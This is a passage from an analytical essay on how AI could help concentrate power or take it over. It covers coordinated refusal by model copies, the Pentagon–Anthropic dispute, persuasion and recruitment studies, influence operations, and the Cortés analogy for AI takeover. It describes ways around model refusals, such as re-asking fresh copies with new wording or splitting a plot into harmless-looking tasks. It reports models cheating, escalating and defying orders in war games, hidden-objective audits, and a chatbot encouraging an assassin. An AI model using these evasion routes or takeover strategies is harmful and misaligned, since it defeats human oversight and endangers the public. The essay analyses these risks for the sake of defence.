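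Rulers have long hired foreign soldiers to try to get the same effect, as Bahrain did. But foreign soldiers are expensive, may leave when the money runs out, and can still be shocked by what they see. AI could also find the organisers of a protest before it grew large enough that anyone had to decide whether to use force. In Leipzig, the crowd was already marching when the local party leader telephoned Berlin.

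A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also have less reason to care about its citizens' health, education or consent. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals tend to be less accountable than those that have to tax their people. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, though, probably because it already had strong institutions, so a country's starting point seems to matter too.

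Each step towards automation could look reasonable at the time. Machines may cost less than police officers, and sending machines into danger instead of people saves lives. Machines could also prevent some atrocities, because soldiers sometimes kill civilians without orders, out of panic or revenge. Some of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 tormented their victims without being told to, while others hid in the woods to avoid shooting. A machine that did only what its orders required would do neither.

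### Why copies of one model refuse together

A plan that needs all of its fifty units to comply, each independently 95 per cent likely to do so, has only about an 8 per cent chance of success. If the units are copies of one AI model, they have the same training, so if one accepts an order, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, where every copy decides the same way, the plan's chance of success is the chance that the model accepts the order, however many units the plan needs.

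The table gives the chance that all fifty units comply. The columns differ in how likely each person in charge of a unit, or each model, is to accept the order.

| Who runs the fifty units | 95% likely to accept | 50% likely | 5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty people who decide independently | 8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Five unrelated models, ten units each | 77% | 3% | almost 0 |
| Fifty copies of one model | 95% | 50% | 5% |

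A leader who needs every unit to obey is always better off with copies of one model than with equally willing people. But the model may be much less willing than the people it replaces. If its training leaves it only 5 per cent likely to accept an illegal order, the chance that every unit obeys falls from 8 to 5 per cent, even though each human officer would have been 95 per cent likely to obey. AI could therefore remove the limit that refusal places on leaders or tighten it, depending on what the model will refuse.

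Using several AI models can help a leader who needs only part of the army. Suppose any one of five models would be enough, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of accepting the leader's plan. The chance that at least one accepts is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 5 per cent for a single model. Buying from several suppliers makes it harder to carry out a plan that needs the whole army, but can make it easier to carry out one that needs only a small part, unless the other suppliers' machines would step in to stop it.

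Real copies also vary somewhat in their answers, so a leader who is refused can ask again. If a model refuses an order 90 per cent of the time, someone who tries twenty times, with a fresh copy and slightly different wording each time, has about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one to agree. Wording that works on one copy will probably work on many others. A fresh copy has no information about earlier refusals unless someone shows it a record of them. By contrast, when General Xu refused to lead his army into Beijing, his superiors could not wipe his memory and try again, and other officers could learn what he had done.

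A plotter could also split the work so that each copy of the AI sees only a harmless part, much as the operators at Oak Ridge turned knobs without knowing they were enriching uranium. Forethought notes that some misuse shows up only across many sessions, and recommends that companies keep logs and review them for suspicious patterns. This makes the process depend on people again, since somebody has to read the logs and act on them.

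Shared refusal is also risky, because if every copy of an AI mistook a lawful order for a criminal one, an army could stop working in the middle of a battle. Generals have good reason to worry about this, and a would-be dictator could cite the same concern to argue for machines that always obey.

### Whether obedience makes AI more dangerous

Some critics of AI safety research conclude that making AI easier to control could make the world less safe. Dictators have always had trouble with their subordinates. Stalin could never be sure what the people around him thought. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on informers who made mistakes or changed sides. Hitler made serious blunders by trying to direct military operations in detail. AI subordinates would remove most of these problems if they reported honestly, never shirked and could keep track of everything.

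The critics add that controllable AI is also more profitable, so safety research speeds up the development of the systems they fear. People who want to seize power may gain the most from this, because they can concentrate on one weak point while defenders have to protect everything and usually have other work to do.

The main reply is that uncontrolled AI would be worse. Companies and governments seem likely to build powerful AI whether or not they can control it, so stopping research on control would not prevent them from building it. The resulting systems might take power for themselves, and if copies of a system cooperated for their own ends, they could be just as unified as a dictator's machines. The risk also depends on the kind of research, since better methods for making a system follow instructions could help a dictator a great deal, while experiments that demonstrate how AI systems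 misbehave would help very little.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson questions whether AI would be worse than a human dictator. Developers reward AI systems for honesty and kindness, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. Someone who seizes power is also likely to be unusually ruthless, and may be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson admits that if an AI system took over, its training must have at least partly failed, and its values could be much stranger than any person's, but still leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

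This seems too optimistic. We can infer little from a chatbot's good manners about what a far more capable system would do with real power. Davidson also expects a much larger share of future systems' training to be on automated tasks, which reward results rather than kindness. And nearly all human rulers want at least some other people to survive, which we cannot safely assume of a misaligned AI.

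The critics are right that control alone does not make AI safe, because it also matters who has that control. But developers could try to build systems that follow ordinary instructions and still refuse to help with a massacre or a coup. If this worked reliably, it would answer much of the criticism.

### What robots and weapons can do so far

AI can already do much of the reading, writing and checking that fills an official's day, but robots are far from being able to replace infantry. Most physical jobs take many steps in a row, so even a low failure rate at each step adds up. A robot that completed each step correctly 96 per cent of the time would finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time.

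Robots can replace soldiers without looking or moving like people. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using remotely controlled drones and ground vehicles, without infantry. The attack still needed willing operators, but they faced much less danger. If one operator can later direct ten machines, a force of a thousand machines will need a hundred operators instead of a thousand.

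Some weapons can already choose targets without an operator. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that fighters in Libya had come under attack the year before from weapons including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can strike without a link to its operator. The panel did not establish whether any drone had killed someone on its own. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the number of autonomous weapons keeps rising. Defence companies have also built command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to carry out an attack, from finding a target to striking it.

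Officials may be easier to replace than soldiers. A leader could automate surveillance, censorship and the prosecution of opponents well before he had a robot army. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let them enforce those laws against people they choose. Refusal by clerks and prosecutors attracts less attention than refusal by soldiers, so the loss of their ability to refuse might also attract little attention.

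### How readily AI systems follow bad instructions

The best direct comparison between people and machines comes from experiments on cheating in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Participants reported die rolls and earned more money for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they only had to set the machine a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, at most 16 per cent were honest. Evidently, many people who would not lie themselves or write an instruction to lie were willing to ask a machine for profit without specifying how to get it.

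In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model. They did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people. But when the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, most people refused, while the language models usually complied. Warnings against cheating reduced the models' cheating, especially when they named the exact forbidden behaviour, but rarely stopped it altogether.

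This supports the worry that replacing people with AI removes some refusals. But the people in these experiments were strangers with no superior supervising them. Soldiers have commanders and comrades, and most of Milgram's volunteers obeyed up to the highest voltage in the baseline version, so the gap in refusals between machines and real soldiers may be smaller. The models were also much older than today's, and a developer might train a model more carefully to refuse killing than to refuse cheating at dice.

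AI systems may not reliably obey orders either. Fujimoto and Benz describe war games in which language models played national leaders. Five models from 2023 or so all tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a later experiment with twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were simulations, and the models are now old, but the results suggest that a leader who replaces officers with AI might no longer face human refusal, yet still lack reliable control.

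### Training AI to refuse illegitimate orders

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has tried to train them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. In January 2026 it published a constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and which the company uses in training. The constitution says that people who did this in the past always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this check. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

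Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Claude should refuse to help in the most extreme cases, whatever the arguments. If Claude finds itself persuaded that helping one group gain enormous power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

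Under the constitution, Claude can object and decline to take part, but it should not deceive its overseers or sabotage their work. This limit makes sense while nobody can be sure that a model's judgement is sound, since a system willing to fight a coup might also fight a lawful government it had misjudged. It also means that Claude's refusal would stop a coup only if the plotters needed Claude's help.

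The passage has other weaknesses. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company may train specialised ones differently. A model that refuses in tests might still give way to a clever argument in a real crisis, which nobody can safely rehearse in full. One careful developer also protects only against plotters who have to rely on its models. If Claude refuses, a leader can use another company's model or one whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are freely available.

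Forethought proposes the simpler rule that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. Under this rule, neither a company nor a model has to decide what counts as a legitimate government. But the law may be unclear when it matters most. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's use of that power. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law to permit what they want to do, and an AI system that followed the law in 1930s Germany would have enforced the laws against Jews.

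Another of Forethought's more tentative ideas is that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could act against a revolt at home. The machines would not have to judge orders, and soldiers would keep their power to refuse where it has mattered most. Forethought warns that the rule could have dangerous exceptions. For example, a ruler might claim that protesters were foreign fighters, and the machines would need some way to tell whether this was true.

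### Audits, divided command and wider access

Rules do not help much if someone has secretly trained a system to break them, so Forethought also recommends audits for hidden loyalties. Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only send the model questions, while the others could examine its weights and training data.

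This is encouraging, but the teams knew that something might be wrong, and the hidden goal had not been planted by a much more capable AI. Forethought expects the hardest case to be a company so far ahead that only its own AI systems could audit its systems, since the auditing system might have the same hidden loyalty. Companies can make tampering harder by dividing development among separate teams and by recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model. The fingerprint lets anyone check later whether the model has changed, but it would not reveal a loyalty that was already there when it was recorded.

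Armies could also divide command of the machines. An officer might control only a small group of them, so a general who wanted to use many would still need human subordinates to cooperate. Or several senior people might have to approve any large operation, and a court might be able to veto it. Forethought also suggests an off-switch that works independently of the AI. Divided command would restore some of the power to refuse orders, but it would slow an army down, and leaders tend to remove such checks when they fear losing a war. An enemy could target the off-switch, as could a plotter who wanted to disable loyal forces.

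Wider access to AI would reduce any one group's advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and key parts of chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. But access to dangerous abilities also helps terrorists and hostile states. Forethought would therefore share strategic advice widely, limit powerful hacking tools at first to people who protect important systems, and have several public bodies oversee weapons design.

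Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it judged its model Claude Mythos too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, early access so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. This probably made those systems safer, but it meant that a private company decided who could defend themselves first.

A leader who already has great power might remove any of these safeguards. Forethought accepts this but argues that they would still help, because many people seize power only when an easy opportunity appears. Safeguards are also easier to agree on before anyone knows who would benefit. The argument seems right for opportunists, but less so for someone who has planned a coup for years.

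### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States in 2026 showed how a government may respond when an AI supplier refuses its terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. His department then declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

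The department feared losing control of software it depended on. An official pointed out that Anthropic could change the model and its safeguards, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The official said this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

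Two courts have since reached different conclusions about two separate designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had acted illegally. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it and had no real basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model. But Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, notes that the order still allows the Pentagon to drop Claude and choose another supplier.

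On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that the department would always need newer versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shaped each one through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

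The refusal in this dispute came from Anthropic, through a contract, rather than from an AI system, and the restrictions were not about coups. But if AI does an army's work, the power to refuse may pass from thousands of soldiers to a few suppliers, whom a government can pressure or replace. Huamani reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other companies' models.

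The department also has a serious argument. In a democracy, voters choose who commands the army but not who manages AI companies, so a supplier that could veto military operations would have a great deal of power and answer to very few people. But a leader planning to abuse his position would make the same argument, and "any lawful use" gives little protection if he also decides what is lawful.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), its petition argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case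 Next?*, 2026). Even if Anthropic wins, the defence department will not have to buy Claude again.

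## AI as an organiser and recruiter of people

Until machines can do all the work, anyone planning something large needs people, and AI could make recruiting and directing them easier. An organiser has to find people who might join, persuade or pay them, and give each of them a task. If the purpose is criminal, the organiser also has to hide it, sometimes from the members. A person could use AI for any of these jobs, and a misaligned AI could do them for its own ends. The AI would need human helpers because it has no body and can't rent a building in its own name. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people using AI. It is strongest for persuasion, which is often not the hardest part of forming a dangerous group.

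### How well AI persuades

Two large studies from 2025 found that a short conversation with a language model can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Both seemed to matter more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods worked by getting models to use more information, but also made them less accurate.

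Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). More than 2,300 people took part, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. A model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could be different, as Nature Asia (2025) notes.

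A skilled person might have done just as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by having models compete with several kinds of human persuader, including canvassers who raise money for a living and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far opinions moved, compared with those of people who had only chatted about something non-political.

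| Persuader | Change in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for a restricted one. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

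Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An organiser who needed lasting commitment would therefore have to keep talking to people, which a model can do cheaply if they are willing to keep listening.

### Getting people to act

People who agree with a cause can still leave the work to others (the free-rider problem), so changing their opinions may bring an organiser very few helpers. The best evidence of AI's ability to recruit is therefore what people do after talking to it.

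*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models spent about seven minutes encouraging each person to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. This raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was very effective at changing their opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight approaches in the second experiment.

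The models changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signatures mostly among people who already did. Getting sympathisers to act may be more useful to an organiser than winning new ones, since a few early joiners can bring in many others, as in Granovetter's crowd.

The models also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the contest with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity, increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

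These acts required only a minute or a few pence from the participants, and the researchers had paid them to have the conversation. Persuading someone to risk prison or kill a stranger is much harder, and nobody could ethically run that experiment. The nearest thing to evidence is a criminal case described in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026). In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI companion on the app Replika that he meant to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. It replied that this was "very wise" and later told him he could do it. Police arrested him, armed with a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge thought the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But Chail was mentally ill and already had the plan when he told the chatbot about it, so he might have gone ahead without the chatbot's encouragement.

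Private conversations are also a poor way to start a revolt or a riot because they don't create common knowledge, as RTLM's broadcasts did in Rwanda. Even if a model convinced a million people, each would still wait for the others unless the model could also show them how many had agreed. AI persuasion therefore seems better suited to things people can do separately, such as signing, donating or taking a paid job.

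### Hiring through a marketplace

An organiser who can pay doesn't need to persuade anyone that the cause is good. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction) hire people for physical tasks. Krook quotes one agent's advertisement for someone to meet its user at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

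Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied the site about two weeks after it opened, when it reported 539,000 registered workers. They collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Two researchers separately judged whether each task raised a security concern, then discussed the 24 on which they disagreed and treated any they couldn't settle as harmless. They classed about 51 tasks, or one in six, as abusive. Most of these involved familiar kinds of online fraud and manipulation, such as opening false accounts, impersonating someone or faking interest on social media. The typical task on the site paid $25 per worker.

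Simple screening rules flagged all the abusive tasks and only one harmless task. This result probably makes screening look easier than it is, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same tasks. Still, the site had no such screening.

The share of abusive tasks on RentAHuman is not unusually high. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site where people hire each other, involved abuse. RentAHuman is new in letting a program do the hiring. About a third of its tasks came through channels built for software, but a person may have been behind any of them. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using these channels for fraud, but only hints of AI agents hiring on their own initiative.

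It is also unclear how much work anyone did. The 303 tasks attracted 50,953 applications, but the site listed only 37 tasks as completed, and for 35 of those it listed no hired worker. One of the researchers applied for a trivial job and did it, but was never accepted or paid. The study therefore shows that many people will apply to work for a machine, but it provides little evidence about whether a machine can organise them.

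Managing people at a distance is hard for anyone. A worker asked to photograph a building can send an old picture, and an AI agent that can't visit the building has to trust the picture or hire a second person to check. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed the evidence on AI agents up to August 2026 and found much better support for the claim that agents can take more kinds of action than for the claim that they reliably finish tasks and recover from mistakes. An agent also needs money. It can spend its user's money if the user has handed over card details, but an agent working against its user would have to earn or steal what it needs.

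### Finding recruits without being reported

The main danger for a violent group in recruiting is that someone will go to the police. Suppose that one person in a thousand would join a plot, and that each person who declines has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. An organiser who asks strangers at random would have to approach about a thousand people for each new member, and about ten of them would report the plot. Using an AI to send the messages faster would not reduce the number of reports per recruit, and the police would learn of the plot sooner.

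Approaching people who are more likely to join would help far more. If one in ten agreed, the organiser could recruit ten members after about 90 refusals, with a 40 per cent chance that nobody had reported anything (0.99⁹⁰). Nobody has shown that AI can identify willing killers this accurately. People confide in chatbots, as Chail did, but this also gives the company running the chatbot a chance to notice them.

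An organiser can avoid most of these risks by not telling people what they are joining. Someone who doesn't know the purpose has little to report and no reason to refuse. The minimum coalition counts only willing participants, so it shrinks with every job that an unwitting person can do. Organisers have occasionally used this method even for the killing itself. In February 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said the men who hired them had told them it was a prank for a video. Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against both.

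The trick is hard to repeat, because people who hear about one death will be wary of similar jobs. It would not have worked in Rwanda, where attackers killed people with machetes for weeks. Unwitting helpers are most useful for preparation, and for attacks that are over before anyone understands them. AI could make it easier to split a plan into innocent-looking jobs and to invent a believable reason for each, but a helper who doesn't know the plan can't fix it when something goes wrong.

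Krook is mainly concerned that an AI could organise a crime for which nobody is responsible. Criminal law normally treats a person who tricks an innocent helper into committing a crime as the one who committed it. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't have criminal intent. So if it goes beyond what its user wanted, or nobody can work out who the user was, there may be no one to convict. The problem gets worse when several agents divide a plan among themselves and each hires different people.

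Krook proposes making users and workers liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they meant no harm, and making developers liable for harm to the public. He rejects punishing the AI itself as impractical. Liability would give workers a reason to ask what a job is for, and some would turn down work if they got no good answer, though it looks harsh on people who have been deceived.

### A Russian front organisation in Latin America

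A Russian propaganda operation shows what unwitting helpers can do for an organiser. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* announced that the company had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind it. The operators, who appeared to be in Russia, ran a body called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026) reports that they used the false name Mia Clark to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research. OpenAI concluded that the researchers had worked in good faith and did not know who employed them.

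The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting stories spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

The operation's greatest success depended on institutions it did not control. The operators claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. Stories about such events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI rated the operation's reach five on a six-point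 scale, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted.

The operators' own account calls for caution because they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to an OpenAI warning quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A high score for reach also doesn't mean anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns affect public opinion.

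AI seems to have done little of the recruiting. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, a Russian operation posing as an independent news outlet already hired freelance writers who didn't know whom they were working for. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators of the new operation mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and that forgeries were a minority of the work. Some of this work left the operation's leaders worse informed. Subordinates have always exaggerated their results, and a chatbot makes it easier to do so convincingly.

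Using the chatbot also got them caught, because OpenAI could read the reports. An operation that ran a freely available model on its own computers would not have this problem.

An Iranian operation that OpenAI banned at the same time got more direct help from AI. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors, and placed nearly 100 pieces in small and medium-sized outlets. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University in South Carolina, told NPR that such an operation would have struggled much more to write convincing English a few years ago. AI let a few people pass as a larger group, so it replaced helpers more than it recruited them. The operators' social media comments, which took even less effort to produce, attracted little attention.

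Invented members can also expose an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts in Israel. Brandt, in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, found that at least three of the experts the institute listed had never heard of it. The Social Research Center was much more convincing because its employees were real people doing real research, but somebody had to pay them.

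### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

A misaligned AI might try to recruit people on a far larger scale by taking sides in existing human conflicts. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues from history that a small force can conquer a much larger society in this way. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

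Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he entered the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war. He seized the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Some Inca generals helped Pizarro take the capital, and the Spanish kept ruling through puppet emperors.

Kokotajlo doubts that steel, horses and guns were enough for the Spanish to conquer Mexico. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably would have failed. Kokotajlo's tentative explanation is that the Spanish also had more experience of this kind of conquest, so they were better at judging whom to ally with and which promises they could break.

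This suggests that AI could take over through conflicts among humans rather than a war between humans and robots. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might end up in charge, using the humans who obey them to put down those who don't. The AI would only need to be somewhat better than its rivals at strategy and diplomacy. It would not need to be stronger than everyone else combined, and Cortés did not need to be either. Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that took the Aztec capital, which fits the argument about coalitions well.

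The most common objection is that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and an epidemic had hit the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests may be possible only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He also cites a case without an epidemic, that of the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had captured key ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men and the help of local allies. But Afonso wanted only ports, and he had more support from home than the conquistadors did.

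Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, so it can't fully explain why his side won. It may better explain why the Spanish were able to rule their former allies afterwards, since epidemics killed most of the native population of Mexico over the following century and made resistance much harder. An AI might find it harder to betray its human allies if they stayed healthy.

The size of the allied army raises another doubt. If 99 per cent of the soldiers were local, one could describe the war as an uprising against the Aztecs that some Spaniards joined. The people of Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades and had their own reasons for using Cortés. In return, the Spanish crown let them keep their own local government for centuries. Human factions could likewise use an AI for their own ends, and many would expect to switch it off afterwards. But Cortés's allies also had their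 own plans, and the Spanish still ended up in control.

Kokotajlo also thinks that the conquerors had few failures, which seems wrong. The Spanish conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. He found no great empire there with a capital to seize and resentful subjects to lead against it. If divisions among the people being conquered decide whether a small force succeeds, a misaligned AI would be most dangerous in a world where people were already close to war with each other.

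The analogy is weakest on safety from attack. The Aztecs could not sail to Spain, and ships kept bringing Cortés men and supplies. An AI system runs in data centres that people own, power and repair, so its opponents could reach everything it depends on, at least until it had copied itself elsewhere or its allies controlled the buildings. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, calls the cases suggestive and does not claim they prove anything about AI. They are good evidence that a small newcomer can win by taking the lead in other people's conflicts, but they don't show how often an AI would succeed this way.

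### Deliberation and resistance

AI could also help people settle disagreements. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind described a system called the Habermas Machine in *Science*. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question, and a language model drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. The members ranked the statements and criticised the top-ranked one, which the model then revised. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

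The experiments involved small groups of strangers with little at stake, and agreeing on a paragraph is much easier than keeping a ceasefire. But a statement that everyone has seen and endorsed creates common knowledge. A process like this could therefore show people that they had misjudged their neighbours' views, as most white Americans had on segregation in 1972, which talking to a chatbot alone can't easily do.

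Opponents of a government could use a similar method. An organiser might ask each worker how many others would have to join a strike before they joined, and call the strike only when enough had answered, so that nobody would have to go first. The workers would have to trust the count, though, and if the answers leaked, the government could arrest the most willing workers before the strike began.

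Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that charities and grassroots activists might also use cheap AI persuasion to compete with richer rivals. But those rivals can buy the same models and pay for many more conversations. Even if everyone had equal access, AI companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. A protest movement that relied on one company's model to organise could lose access to it overnight if the government put pressure on the company.

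## AI systems as a coalition of their own

An AI that recruits people has to rely on them, and they may take its money and do nothing, or go to the police. The AI could instead work with other AI systems, including copies of itself. The danger from such a coalition would depend on how many systems can run at once, which is easier to estimate, and on whether they would take the same side.

### How many copies could run

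In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined even if none of them were cleverer than a person. Earlier writers had mostly imagined one superhuman mind that invents new weapons or manipulates everyone it talks to. Karnofsky assumed only that AI systems can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and that for some reason they coordinate against us. He thought enough of them could earn money, recruit human allies, break into computers and develop weapons until they were stronger than everyone else. He compared them to a vast number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

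His estimate of their number starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation, he assumed that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more efficiently, so there might soon be billions of them.

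Karnofsky assumed that the system would arrive in about 2036, as a single model from a single training run. He used a running cost one-tenth of the report's central estimate, which would instead give 30 million copies. The developer would also need as much money for running copies as it had spent on training. Karnofsky argues that people who had paid for a speculative project would pay at least as much again once it had worked.

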